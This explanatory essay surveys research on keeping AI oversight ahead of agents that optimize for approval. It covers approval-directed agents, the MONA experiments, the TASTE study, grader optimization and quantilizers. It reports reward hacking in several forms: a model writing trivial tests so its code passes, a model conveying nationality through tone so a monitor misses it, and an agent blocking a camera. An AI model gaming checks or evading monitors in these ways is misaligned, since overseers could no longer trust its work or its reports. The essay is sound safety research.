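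The model in which one plan in 1,000 has an attractive hidden flaw shows roughly how good the help must be. Suppose AI helpers expose 90% of the flawed plans, chosen at random, and never reject a sound one. With 1,000 plans to compare, the chance of a flawed winner falls from 33% to 4%. With 10,000 plans it falls from 83% to about 20%, and with 100,000 from 99% to about 57%. These figures are optimistic, because a search would favor the kinds of flaw that helpers miss. Even so, they show that helpers with a fixed success rate only delay the problem. To keep the risk low as more plans are compared, the helpers must improve too.

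Some attacks leave no time for discussion, such as a proposal that takes over the overseer's computer when opened. For these, Christiano suggests having slightly weaker AI systems inspect the approval process beforehand. People may have more reason to trust weaker systems, but those systems must anticipate attacks that a stronger one could invent. Christiano elsewhere proposed a related safeguard, in which a slightly less intelligent filter screened every output before the overseer saw it. He withdrew it after realizing that the stronger systems might communicate implicitly with the filter, so limiting the filter's intelligence did not guarantee safety.

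Christiano's last reason is that the overseer's approval could also govern how the agent thinks. Arthur would then take each mental step because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of searching for a sentence that makes him overlook the drainage, so Arthur would not start looking for Hugh's mistakes. The lowest-level routines could not work this way, since even predicting approval requires computation, but Christiano hopes that they would be weaker than the overseer.

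Christiano says the biggest question is whether this internal arrangement is plausible. It requires people to see and control an AI's internal steps, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network based only on its outputs. Hugh could also misjudge an internal step, just as he could an action. Christiano concludes that he has no credible, concrete scenario in which maximizing approval is especially problematic, though he would be more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

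### The pseudo-genie

In the comments on Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Christiano defended part of this position against Yudkowsky with what he called a pseudo-genie. He started with a genie that behaves safely because it consults people at every important point. The pseudo-genie consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what they would say. Christiano thought the original genie would quickly become impractical, because people might need AI help to answer its questions, and those AIs would have questions of their own.

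His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically. His strong claim was that, if people behave sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the real genie would have avoided. He set aside one exception, an AI that suspects it is in a simulation and so makes bizarre predictions.

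The strong claim matters because no predictor is perfect. Christiano argued that ordinary mistakes about people produce unwanted results, but not a machine that intelligently pursues alien goals. The pseudo-genie doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its users won't give instructions that get them killed.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that an approval-directed system would seek out a lethal proposal that people would approve by mistake. This could happen even if the system predicted their approval correctly. The objection doesn't refute the weak claim, since a real genie that searched for approval would find the same proposal. But the weak claim gives little reassurance, because it implies only that accurate predictions can replace real answers without adding much danger, and leaves open whether the system was safe with real answers.

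In a December 31 reply, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, on two conditions. People's answers must not depend on having seen earlier questions that the AI only simulated, and the change must not create new ways for the AI to optimize its operator. But he doubted that most genies worth building could predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

Yudkowsky had more reservations about the strong claim. Suppose a person can look into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The person looks into nine, finds red balls and says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The prediction is reasonable given what the AI has observed, but to the person it is an obvious and serious mistake. Yudkowsky thought human values might include cases like the tenth barrel, and he saw this as a reason to keep asking real people.

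Small errors could also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in at least one round of commands out of 100. Silence is the best prediction for any single round, so an AI that always chose the most likely answer would never predict the remark. If a person had an independent 1% chance of making the remark in each round, they would make it at least once in 63% of 100-round sessions. An AI that drew its predictions at random, in proportion to their probability, would preserve that figure.

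Christiano conceded that something may go wrong if plans are optimized not to be classed as objectionable, which limits the pseudo-genie argument. The classifier he had in mind would screen predictions of what a human would instruct, and no search has selected those predictions for getting past the screen. An approval-directed agent does select its actions for a high rating, and Christiano noted in the same exchange that using approval in place of imitation might raise additional concerns. His four reasons have to cover that case. They might hold where a classifier would fail, because an overseer with AI helpers, unlike a fixed classifier, can investigate each new proposal.

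Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed that a sufficiently accurate predictor could replace most human answers. They still disagreed about how accurate such predictors would be and how many small faults a design can tolerate. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. He suspected Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor structural problems add up to disaster.

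### Knowing what the agent knows

AI help can keep Hugh ahead of Arthur only if Hugh has access to everything relevant that Arthur knows, a condition researchers call informed oversight. If Arthur knows that the clay under a house holds water and Hugh doesn't, Arthur can foresee which plans Hugh will overrate, even if Hugh reasons better.

The condition has a simple mathematical form. Let $G$ be what the agent knows and $H$ what the overseer knows, and suppose the overseer draws the right conclusions, so that approval equals the expected true value of a plan given $H$, or $A(p) = \mathbb{E}[V(p) \mid H]$. If $H$ contains everything in $G$, the law of iterated expectations gives

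$$\mathbb{E}[A(p) \mid G] = \mathbb{E}[V(p) \mid G]$$

The agent's forecast of a plan's approval then equals its forecast of the plan's true value. The plan with the highest expected approval is the one the agent expects to be best, and the agent cannot identify any plan that the overseer will overrate. If the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, the two forecasts can differ, and a search for approval will favor plans that the agent expects the overseer to overrate.

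The equation holds only if the overseer reasons correctly as well as being informed. A homeowner who hears that the soil is clay, but doesn't know what clay does to a cellar, still has the blind spot. Helpers must therefore explain why a fact matters as well as stating it. The result also covers only errors that the agent can foresee. If ratings contain random noise, best-of-n selection or training on people's actual ratings will still favor plans that scored well by luck.

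Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, pressed Christiano on this condition in a written discussion in December 2022. Alfour imagined a supervising AI that can judge plans reaching one day ahead. The planning AI it supervises learns to avoid bad one-day plans, then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long-term plan. The supervisor and the humans approve it because they cannot judge plans that reach that far ahead.

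Christiano asked how the planner could learn to plan years ahead without the supervisor gaining the same ability. In the simple design they discussed, both are outputs of one neural network and learn from the same data. The planner proposes plans, and its reward depends on how people, with AI help, judge the consequences. The supervisor answers questions about those consequences, and people reward it for answers they judge accurate, again with AI help. If the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor sees the result too. Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, but he didn't require it to foresee everything.

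This is a good reply to the idea that only the planner would improve. But a network can contain knowledge without using it in its answers, and Christiano said that his research focused on that problem. He hoped that training could always find the strategy of reporting what the planner believes, and would settle on another strategy only if it scored better. An answer that people find more convincing than the truth would score better, so optimizing the supervisor's answers can cause the same Goodhart effect as optimizing plans. Christiano's approach can still help if people judge a narrow question, such as whether the cellar will flood, more reliably than they judge the whole plan.

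Alfour also worried that the planner would come to rely on notes, tools and other systems outside the shared network, so the supervisor would know only part of what shaped the plans. In the simplest case, the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. Christiano broadly agreed that several standard safety techniques, including training on human feedback, would not address the risks from this larger system.

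### Training on approval one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) test a method close to Christiano's idea of approving single actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards, so the agent can learn an early action whose only benefit is that it corrupts a later evaluation. They call this problem multi-step reward hacking, and define it as an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

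MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action on the reward for that action alone, without counting rewards from later steps:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

Here $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the agent takes in situation $s_i$, $r^I$ is its immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The training can reward only foresight that comes from the overseer. If an early action is useful later only through a trick that the overseer doesn't anticipate, the agent gets no credit for it.

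The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI grader rewarded the tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to a lower training score but better programs.

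In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to avoid the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

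It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English teacher had an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality.

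The third was a simple grid world where an agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used a block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the overseer's advice was noisier, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without leading the agent to obstruct the camera.

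These results support Christiano's claim that approving single actions can prevent failures an overseer would not have detected. The monitor in the loan experiment never learned to recognize coded summaries. The model had no incentive to write them, because later success did not add to the reward for a summary. The environments were small, however, and the two that used language models had only two steps each.

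The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by how well a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from it. The trained model learned to encode nationality for the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. This requirement is uncomfortable because checking results is also the obvious way to discover that an overseer has been approving bad actions.

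MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer. A chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. The researchers' analysis of incentives found that a MONA agent still has a reason to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well. They advise designers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size that could cause unacceptable harm. They do not know how small the steps would have to be for strongly superhuman systems.

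When an operator approves a complete plan at once, the whole plan counts as one step, so every part of it can help to hide a flaw and MONA offers no protection. Approving the plan in smaller parts restores the protection but gives up strategies whose early moves make sense only later. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct reward hacking.

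### How well AI models judge research proposals

Within a single step, Christiano's proposal depends on whether AI helpers can recognize flaws that people miss. In *TASTE*, a project from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which are plans whose quality is hard to verify in advance.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other researchers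 would have agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The kinds of mistakes matter as much as their number, because an AI optimizing for approval could exploit any that follow a pattern. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the research question, although they had been told not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. A planner optimized against such a judge would learn to write proposals that echo the request.

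The comparison with humans is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the project's authors agreed that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither group had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

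Christiano's helpers need to raise objections that people will recognize as correct, but they don't need to rank proposals on their own, so a poor judge might still be a useful critic. The closest evidence in the TASTE experiment comes from the researchers' own discussions. Baig and colleagues measured how often each researcher's preferences matched those of people outside the discussion. Across all judgments, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, though the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

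Talking about the proposals therefore did not increase the researchers' overall agreement with outsiders. It may have helped them recognize which of their judgments to trust. That would be useful to an operator who can reject a plan when unsure. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of good judgment, because researchers who share a blind spot will agree about a flawed proposal.

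## Building AI that does not aim at evaluations

Christiano hopes to keep evaluators ahead of an AI that seeks their approval. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks nobody should build an AI that seeks approval. In three essays from late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argued that an AI should care directly about the result people want, because it would then have no reason to look for plans that its evaluators misjudge.

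### Grader optimization

Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader (his word for an evaluator) scores them. Suppose people want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train an actor whose motive is to find plans that the grader scores highly. Turner calls this grader optimization. The term applies only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded some plans, but he isn't a grader-optimizer, because his goal is to have fun rather than to find a plan he rates highly.

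If the training works perfectly, the actor chooses plans by their scores. Diamonds matter to it only because diamond-making plans often score well. If a plan that makes no diamonds would score higher, the actor prefers that plan, and nothing in its motives counts against the choice. It is aligned with the grader's verdicts about diamonds, which Turner considers not even a close proxy for diamonds. He contrasts the actor with two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He would expect both people to go on making diamonds if they became superintelligent, but he would not expect this of an AI that wanted high diamond ratings.

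An actor can exploit a grader without tampering with it. Suppose the grader is hypothetical, such as an Albert Einstein who rates each plan after long thought. The actor cannot bribe him, but it can look for a plan that he would overrate.

Turner also points out that the problem is no easier for simple goals. He expects a superintelligent actor searching a large space of real-world plans to exploit a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers as surely as a grader for human values. He concludes that the design is at fault, because one part tries to fool another while the designers try to prevent it. He is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. Christiano's proposal depends on the overseer having that kind of advantage. Turner's percentages are personal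 judgments, however, and he gives no derivation for them.

Turner allows some exceptions. A grader that accepts only one sequence of actions, which its designers wrote out in advance, leaves nothing to exploit, but it only allows plans that people could have written themselves. Approval-directed agents that choose among a few simple actions should also have little room to exploit their overseers. He expects serious trouble once an action can be something like a three-paragraph description in English.

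Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital-money proposal, thought the argument would also imply that charitable grant-making is doomed, which nobody believes. Funders read many proposals written to win their approval, but they recognize the danger and try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner replied that funders have to do this because people already pursue status and power, but that someone designing the applicants from scratch would be foolish to make them care only about the funders' verdict.

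### Two schoolchildren

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she can choose what he cares about. Turner calls the son "value-child" if he cares about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" if he cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first both children study. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate plans, and follows the one with the highest rating. As he gets to know her better, he realizes that she has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans that keep him near the teacher get slightly higher ratings than they deserve. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. He has found a flaw in how his mother judges plans, and by his own standard he is doing better than before.

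Turner then imagines both children becoming far more intelligent. Evaluation-child discovers that if he writes a strange series of symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine. No amount of homework would get a rating that high. Value-child might think of the same plan, but he would reject it because it gets no work done. Its effect on his mother's judgment wouldn't make it more attractive to him.

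Value-child does evaluate plans. In Turner's account of the child's first day, value-child predicts that if he stays with friends who are talking about a video game, he will daydream through math class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He decides partly by judging that one course of action means more learning than another, but he isn't trying to produce plans that he will rate highly.

Value-child can also be badly wrong. The commenter tailcalled imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that something like this could happen. He claims only that value-child isn't searching for plans that he himself will overrate, whereas evaluation-child is searching for plans that his mother will overrate.

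### Choosing how to search

The optimizer's curse is still a problem for an agent that cares about diamonds, since a hard search for diamond-making plans will turn up some that only appear to make diamonds. Turner answers that a reflective agent can think about its own thinking, so it also chooses how to search. Charles Foster, an early reader of the essays, commented that a simple maximizer considers what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated plans by method Y.

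In simplified form, let $W(p)$ be how good plan $p$ really is by the agent's own values, and let $p_m$ be the plan the agent would end up choosing if it searched by method $m$. A reflective agent prefers the method with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(p_m)\right]$$

This expectation already accounts for the tendency of some methods to return overrated plans. In the model where one plan in 1,000 has an attractive hidden flaw, an agent that cared about true value and knew the odds would prefer the best-looking of 100 plans to the best-looking of 10,000, even though it couldn't tell which plans were flawed. An agent that cared about the score would choose the best-looking of 10,000.

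Turner's own, more exotic example is a diamond-making AI that could simulate superintelligent beings, which would persuade it that simulating them leads to an enormous number of diamonds. Considering this plan in detail might convince the AI, but it can predict beforehand that doing so would leave it with few diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. Turner's agent avoids such thoughts because they interfere with its own goal of making diamonds, whereas Christiano's internally approval-directed agent would avoid them because its overseer would disapprove.

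This protection depends on how well the agent knows its own weaknesses. An agent unaware of the flaw in the 1-in-1,000 model would have no reason to stop at 100 plans. Dai argued that human history is discouraging, because people care about real things and don't usually set out to deceive themselves, yet they regularly join cults and invent destructive ideologies, some of them while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. But he thought that in most such cases other people had optimized the ideas to win converts, and that the risk was still far smaller than for an agent seeking out such ideas on purpose.

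Dai also worried that an AI that doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan might lose to competitors that do. Turner expects the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan must spend effort defending its judgment against the most misleading ones.

### The same argument applied to learned values

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, accepted that an AI searching for highly rated plans might trick its evaluator, but he disputed that Turner's alternative was any safer. In nearly every promising proposal, he wrote, people supply information about what is good, and that information influences which plans the AI selects. If something goes slightly wrong, the AI will select strongly for something other than what people want. A grader-optimizer will select plans that fool the grader, and an AI with values of its own will select plans that serve the wrong values. Shah thought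 Turner had described the first failure in detail and left out the second.

He gave the mother a third possible son, "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. His mother tried to instill her values in him but missed slightly. He pursues the values he ended up with as well as he can, and he isn't trying to fool anyone.

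Turner had also observed that people usually compare only two or three plans, which greatly limits the optimizer's curse. Shah replied that comparing so few plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because the plans are presumably not random, and we then have to ask how the agent came up with them.

Turner's reply rests on his view that a value is a collection of many small influences on decisions, which he calls shards, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy may reach for it on sight, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. Without the last of these, the person would still value candy. Similarly, two students who care about school will probably both do well, even if one leans toward grades and the other toward learning. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the actor can think of, because the actor can exploit a single badly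 overrated plan.

Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but he thought adding a wrong influence was more dangerous than losing a right one. If people reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real stones, the AI may come to persistently favor plans that produce pictures. If they reward it for making diamonds while it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later cover the universe in clear quartz. Turner himself held that values direct the agent's intelligence, which means mistaken values direct it too. Shah also thought Turner asked too much of graders, which can contain errors as long as the actor can't exploit them.

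Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a related objection. A programmer who wants diamonds might build an AI that also wants diamonds but understands the word differently. The AI then finds what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, but the programmer thinks it is exploiting a loophole. Byrnes thought this was the same conflict as between actor and grader, and that it only seems to vanish because the description of the AI's mind leaves out the programmer. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that grader optimization means optimizing mainly or only for a grader's output.

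Turner answered a similar criticism from someone else by arguing that a child who likes mocha, and whose parent likes latte, isn't searching for drinks that maximize the difference between their tastes. He granted that some differences in values are disastrous, as when an AI wants paperclips and people want love, but he denied that such differences are a case of the optimizer's curse.

Both sides have a point, because there are two kinds of error. Let $V(p)$ be the true value of a plan to people, $W(p)$ its value by the AI's own standard, and $\hat W(p)$ the AI's estimate of $W(p)$. Then

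$$\hat W(p) = V(p) + \big[W(p)-V(p)\big] + \big[\hat W(p)-W(p)\big]$$

The last bracket is the AI's error in judging plans by its own standard. The AI has a reason to keep this error small, and Turner's argument about reflection applies to it. The first bracket is the difference between the AI's values and people's, which the AI has no reason to reduce. This is the error Shah and Byrnes have in mind. For example, if an AI has learned to value only dry cellars in houses, careful reflection will lead it to plan very dry cellars, but the houses may still fall down. Turner would object to the notation because he doesn't think values assign a number to every plan, but the two errors are distinct however one describes values.

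### Is Turner's own agent a grader-optimizer?

Turner sketched a diamond-making agent in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts a change if the part of it that values diamonds responds more strongly to the predicted consequences. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah was surprised, because this looked to him like a search for plans that score highly on an internal grader. If that counted as safe, he saw no reason to condemn approval-directed agents.

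Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would evaluate plans by how strongly the diamond-valuing part would respond to them, and would also generate different changes from the agent in the code. That agent looks for better ways to make diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer would look for better ways to excite its own diamond detector. Shah still couldn't find a definition that separated the code from approval-directed agents.

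Another commenter compared this to human motivation. People do what they feel motivated to do, almost by definition, but only hedonists plan around getting the pleasant feeling itself. Turner agreed. The comparison makes his distinction clear for an agent that represents its evaluator and plans around it, but the distinction is harder to apply to a search that keeps whatever raises an internal score.

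In an exchange with Foster, who defended Turner, Shah asked for a problem that affects grader-optimizers and has no counterpart in agents with direct values. Foster answered that a grader-optimizer wants to manipulate its grader even when the designers have given it exactly the motive they intended. Shah objected that Foster was comparing an agent with a flawed grader to an agent with correct values, and asked for a story in which a grader-optimizer fails and a comparable agent with direct values does not. Foster responded that a grader-optimizer needs both an actor that reliably aims at the grader's verdict and a grader the actor cannot exploit, while an agent with direct values needs only the right values. When another commenter made a similar argument, Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters as well as their number.

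### Motive and training signal

The debate often confuses how a finished agent chooses its plans with how training could produce such an agent. Turner's case against grader optimization is about the finished agent. He explicitly does not object to people grading an agent's behavior during training, and he describes how he would train a diamond-making AI by rewarding a pretrained model whenever it collects diamonds. The reward changes the agent's habits of thought, but the agent doesn't necessarily come to want the reward.

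Foster's example was an agent that learns to do a backflip from human ratings. Although people never define a backflip precisely, the agent may learn to do one without learning to predict its raters' judgments and aim for them. His other example shows why one can't tell from good ratings what an agent has learned. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level might learn to seek either the coin or the right-hand end. Both goals earn the same reward until somebody moves the coin. Similarly, an AI trained on people's ratings of building plans might come to care about sound houses, about approval, or about plans that resemble the ones people approved before.

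Turner's argument largely settles which agents have a motive to exploit their evaluators. An agent that wants only a high score has every reason to use any plan it can find that its evaluator overrates, while an agent that wants the same things people want does not. The argument doesn't establish that training on evaluations will produce the second kind of agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a sequel from December 2022, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural, and says it is easy to tell plausible stories in which training succeeds without it. Such stories show that success is possible, but Shah was asking how likely it is.

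Training can also exploit an evaluator's blind spots whatever the agent's motive. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model hinted at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It may have been aiming at a high score, or it may just have picked up a way of writing that earned one. The experiment doesn't show which, and the summaries were misleading in either case. Motive would matter more after training, because an agent that wanted high scores would have a reason to look for weaknesses in a new monitor, unlike one that had only picked up the habit.

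If Turner is right, evaluators have an easier job, because they need to judge well during training but don't have to withstand every plan the AI later invents. Shah doubted that the job would be that much easier. An agent that becomes much more intelligent could damage its own values in the process, as people might if they could edit their own brains. To avoid this, it would need caution that people would have to instill. A good grader could show the same caution, for instance by refusing any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match.

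The two men disagreed more about theory than about practice. Shah expected that most AI systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals, even if developers trained them with the kind of AI-assisted oversight Christiano favors. He thought this oversight would be useful for instilling those goals because it helps people notice when an agent has learned something slightly different from what they intended. Turner agreed that these methods would produce agents with direct goals, and he welcomed this. But he thought that researchers who kept picturing AI as a grader-optimizer would waste years trying to build graders that no one could exploit.

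Foster and Shah eventually agreed that being able to read a model's reasoning would help with either design. People could check during training whether they were reinforcing the right motives, or check later whether the AI had chosen a plan because it would work or because it would fool the grader. Foster asked why anyone with that ability wouldn't use it to give the AI the right values. Shah answered that people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. A grader can take this uncertainty into account. If it's unclear whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people decide, whereas an AI that already values diamonds will go on making them. Shah preferred the grader-optimizer for tasks of that kind, if he had to choose between the two designs.

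## Limiting how hard the AI searches

Another response to Goodhart effects keeps human approval as the target but limits how hard the AI optimizes for it. In the model where one plan in 1,000 has an attractive hidden flaw, comparing 100 plans gave much better results than comparing 10,000.

### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means doing a task well enough and then stopping. If asked for a dry cellar, a mild optimizer would plan one that satisfies a competent builder. It wouldn't keep looking for ways to raise the chance of dryness from 99.9% to 99.99%. That search might lead to a plan that drains the groundwater from the whole street.

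Even an AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one cellar dry, has no reason to stop if it maximizes the probability of success, because it can always make success slightly more certain. A "satisficer", an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, is milder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes it as an agent that takes the first action whose value passes a threshold. But the threshold excludes only plans that look bad. If the threshold is 2, a plan that scores 5 because of a hidden flaw passes as easily as a sound plan that scores 2.1. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job, since the maximizer's plan would pass the threshold too.

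### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an algorithm for mild optimization called a quantilizer. It requires a trusted source, which is a probability distribution $\gamma$ over plans that people consider reasonably safe. The source might give each plan the probability that a person would propose it. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring plans that together make up a fraction $q$ of the source's probability, then picks one of them at random. For example, an operator could approximate a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ by drawing 10,000 plans from the source, keeping the 1,000 with the highest scores and choosing one of those at random.

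At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the source. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to plans the source could produce. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer with a human source as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score steers it toward good results, and the source steers it away from bizarre methods, such as lowering the cancer rate by making people die of something else.

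*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the source of plans to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will probably be fine, without having to trust any particular apple. Someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple might end up choosing only among bad ones.

### A bound on the harm

Let $c(p) \ge 0$ be the harm that plan $p$ would do and that its score does not reflect. Taylor proved that a quantilizer $Q_q$ can expect at most $1/q$ times as much of this harm as the trusted source:

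$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q_q}[c(p)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\gamma}[c(p)]$$

The proof rests on a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. A quantilizer gives every plan above the cutoff the probability $\gamma(p)/q$ and every plan below it zero. A plan exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than $\gamma(p)/q$. So $Q_q(p) \le \gamma(p)/q$ for every plan. Multiplying both sides by $c(p)$ keeps the inequality because $c(p)$ is not negative, and adding up over all plans gives

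$$\sum_p Q_q(p)\,c(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p \gamma(p)\,c(p)$$

This proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds no matter how attractive the flawed plans look or how many flaws the evaluators miss. Even if the evaluators gave every flawed plan the highest possible score, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose flawed plans at most ten times as often as the source does.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any strategy that guarantees the same limit on harm. Suppose people know only the average harm that the source does, and a strategy makes one plan twenty times likelier than it was under the source. In the worst case, all the harm comes from that plan, and the strategy does twenty times as much harm as the source. To guarantee at most ten times the source's harm, a strategy must not make any plan more than ten times likelier. The quantilizer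 scores highest because it puts as much probability as this limit allows on the best-scoring plans.

The requirement that harm is never negative is restrictive. If $c(p)$ is the amount by which approval exceeds true value, it means that evaluators never underrate a plan. Suppose ordinary building plans include fire exits, evaluators give no marks for them, and the highest-scoring plans leave them out. The quantilizer would then lose a benefit that the formula leaves out. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if there is a known limit on how much a plan can be underrated. If plans can be overrated or underrated without limit, only imitating the source has any guarantee.

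### What the quantilizer gives up

If each flawed plan in the 1-in-1,000 model counts as one unit of harm, the bound limits the chance of drawing a flawed plan. That chance is at most 0.001/0.1, or 1%, when the AI draws from the top 10% of plans, and at most 0.001/0.01, or 10%, when it draws from the top 1%.

| How the AI chooses a plan | Bound on the chance of a flaw | Actual chance | Average approval score | Average true value |
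|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the source | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.77 | 1.65 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 7.4% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Best of 10,000 | none | 83% | 4.57 | −7.7 |

Compared with picking the best of 10,000 plans, drawing from the top 10% lowers approval by 2.8 points and drawing from the top 1% lowers it by 1.8 points, but the average true value rises by more than nine points. The actual chance of a flaw is close to the bound for the top 10% because nearly all flawed plans score above that cutoff. The bound is looser for the top 1% because only about three-quarters of flawed plans score that high.

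Carey tested the idea on three control tasks, each with a reward that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its designer wanted it to travel. Carey trained networks to act as quantilizers by imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard.

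On the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions do much better than the average one.

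### Drawing fewer candidates

Developers more often limit a search by keeping $n$ small in best-of-n selection. The winner can be flawed only if at least one of the $n$ candidates is, so the chance of a flawed winner is at most $n$ times the share of flawed plans. Best-of-10 therefore has the same upper bound on that chance as a draw from the top 10%. In the 1-in-1,000 model, the average true value is 1.4 for best-of-10 and 1.65 for the top-10% draw.

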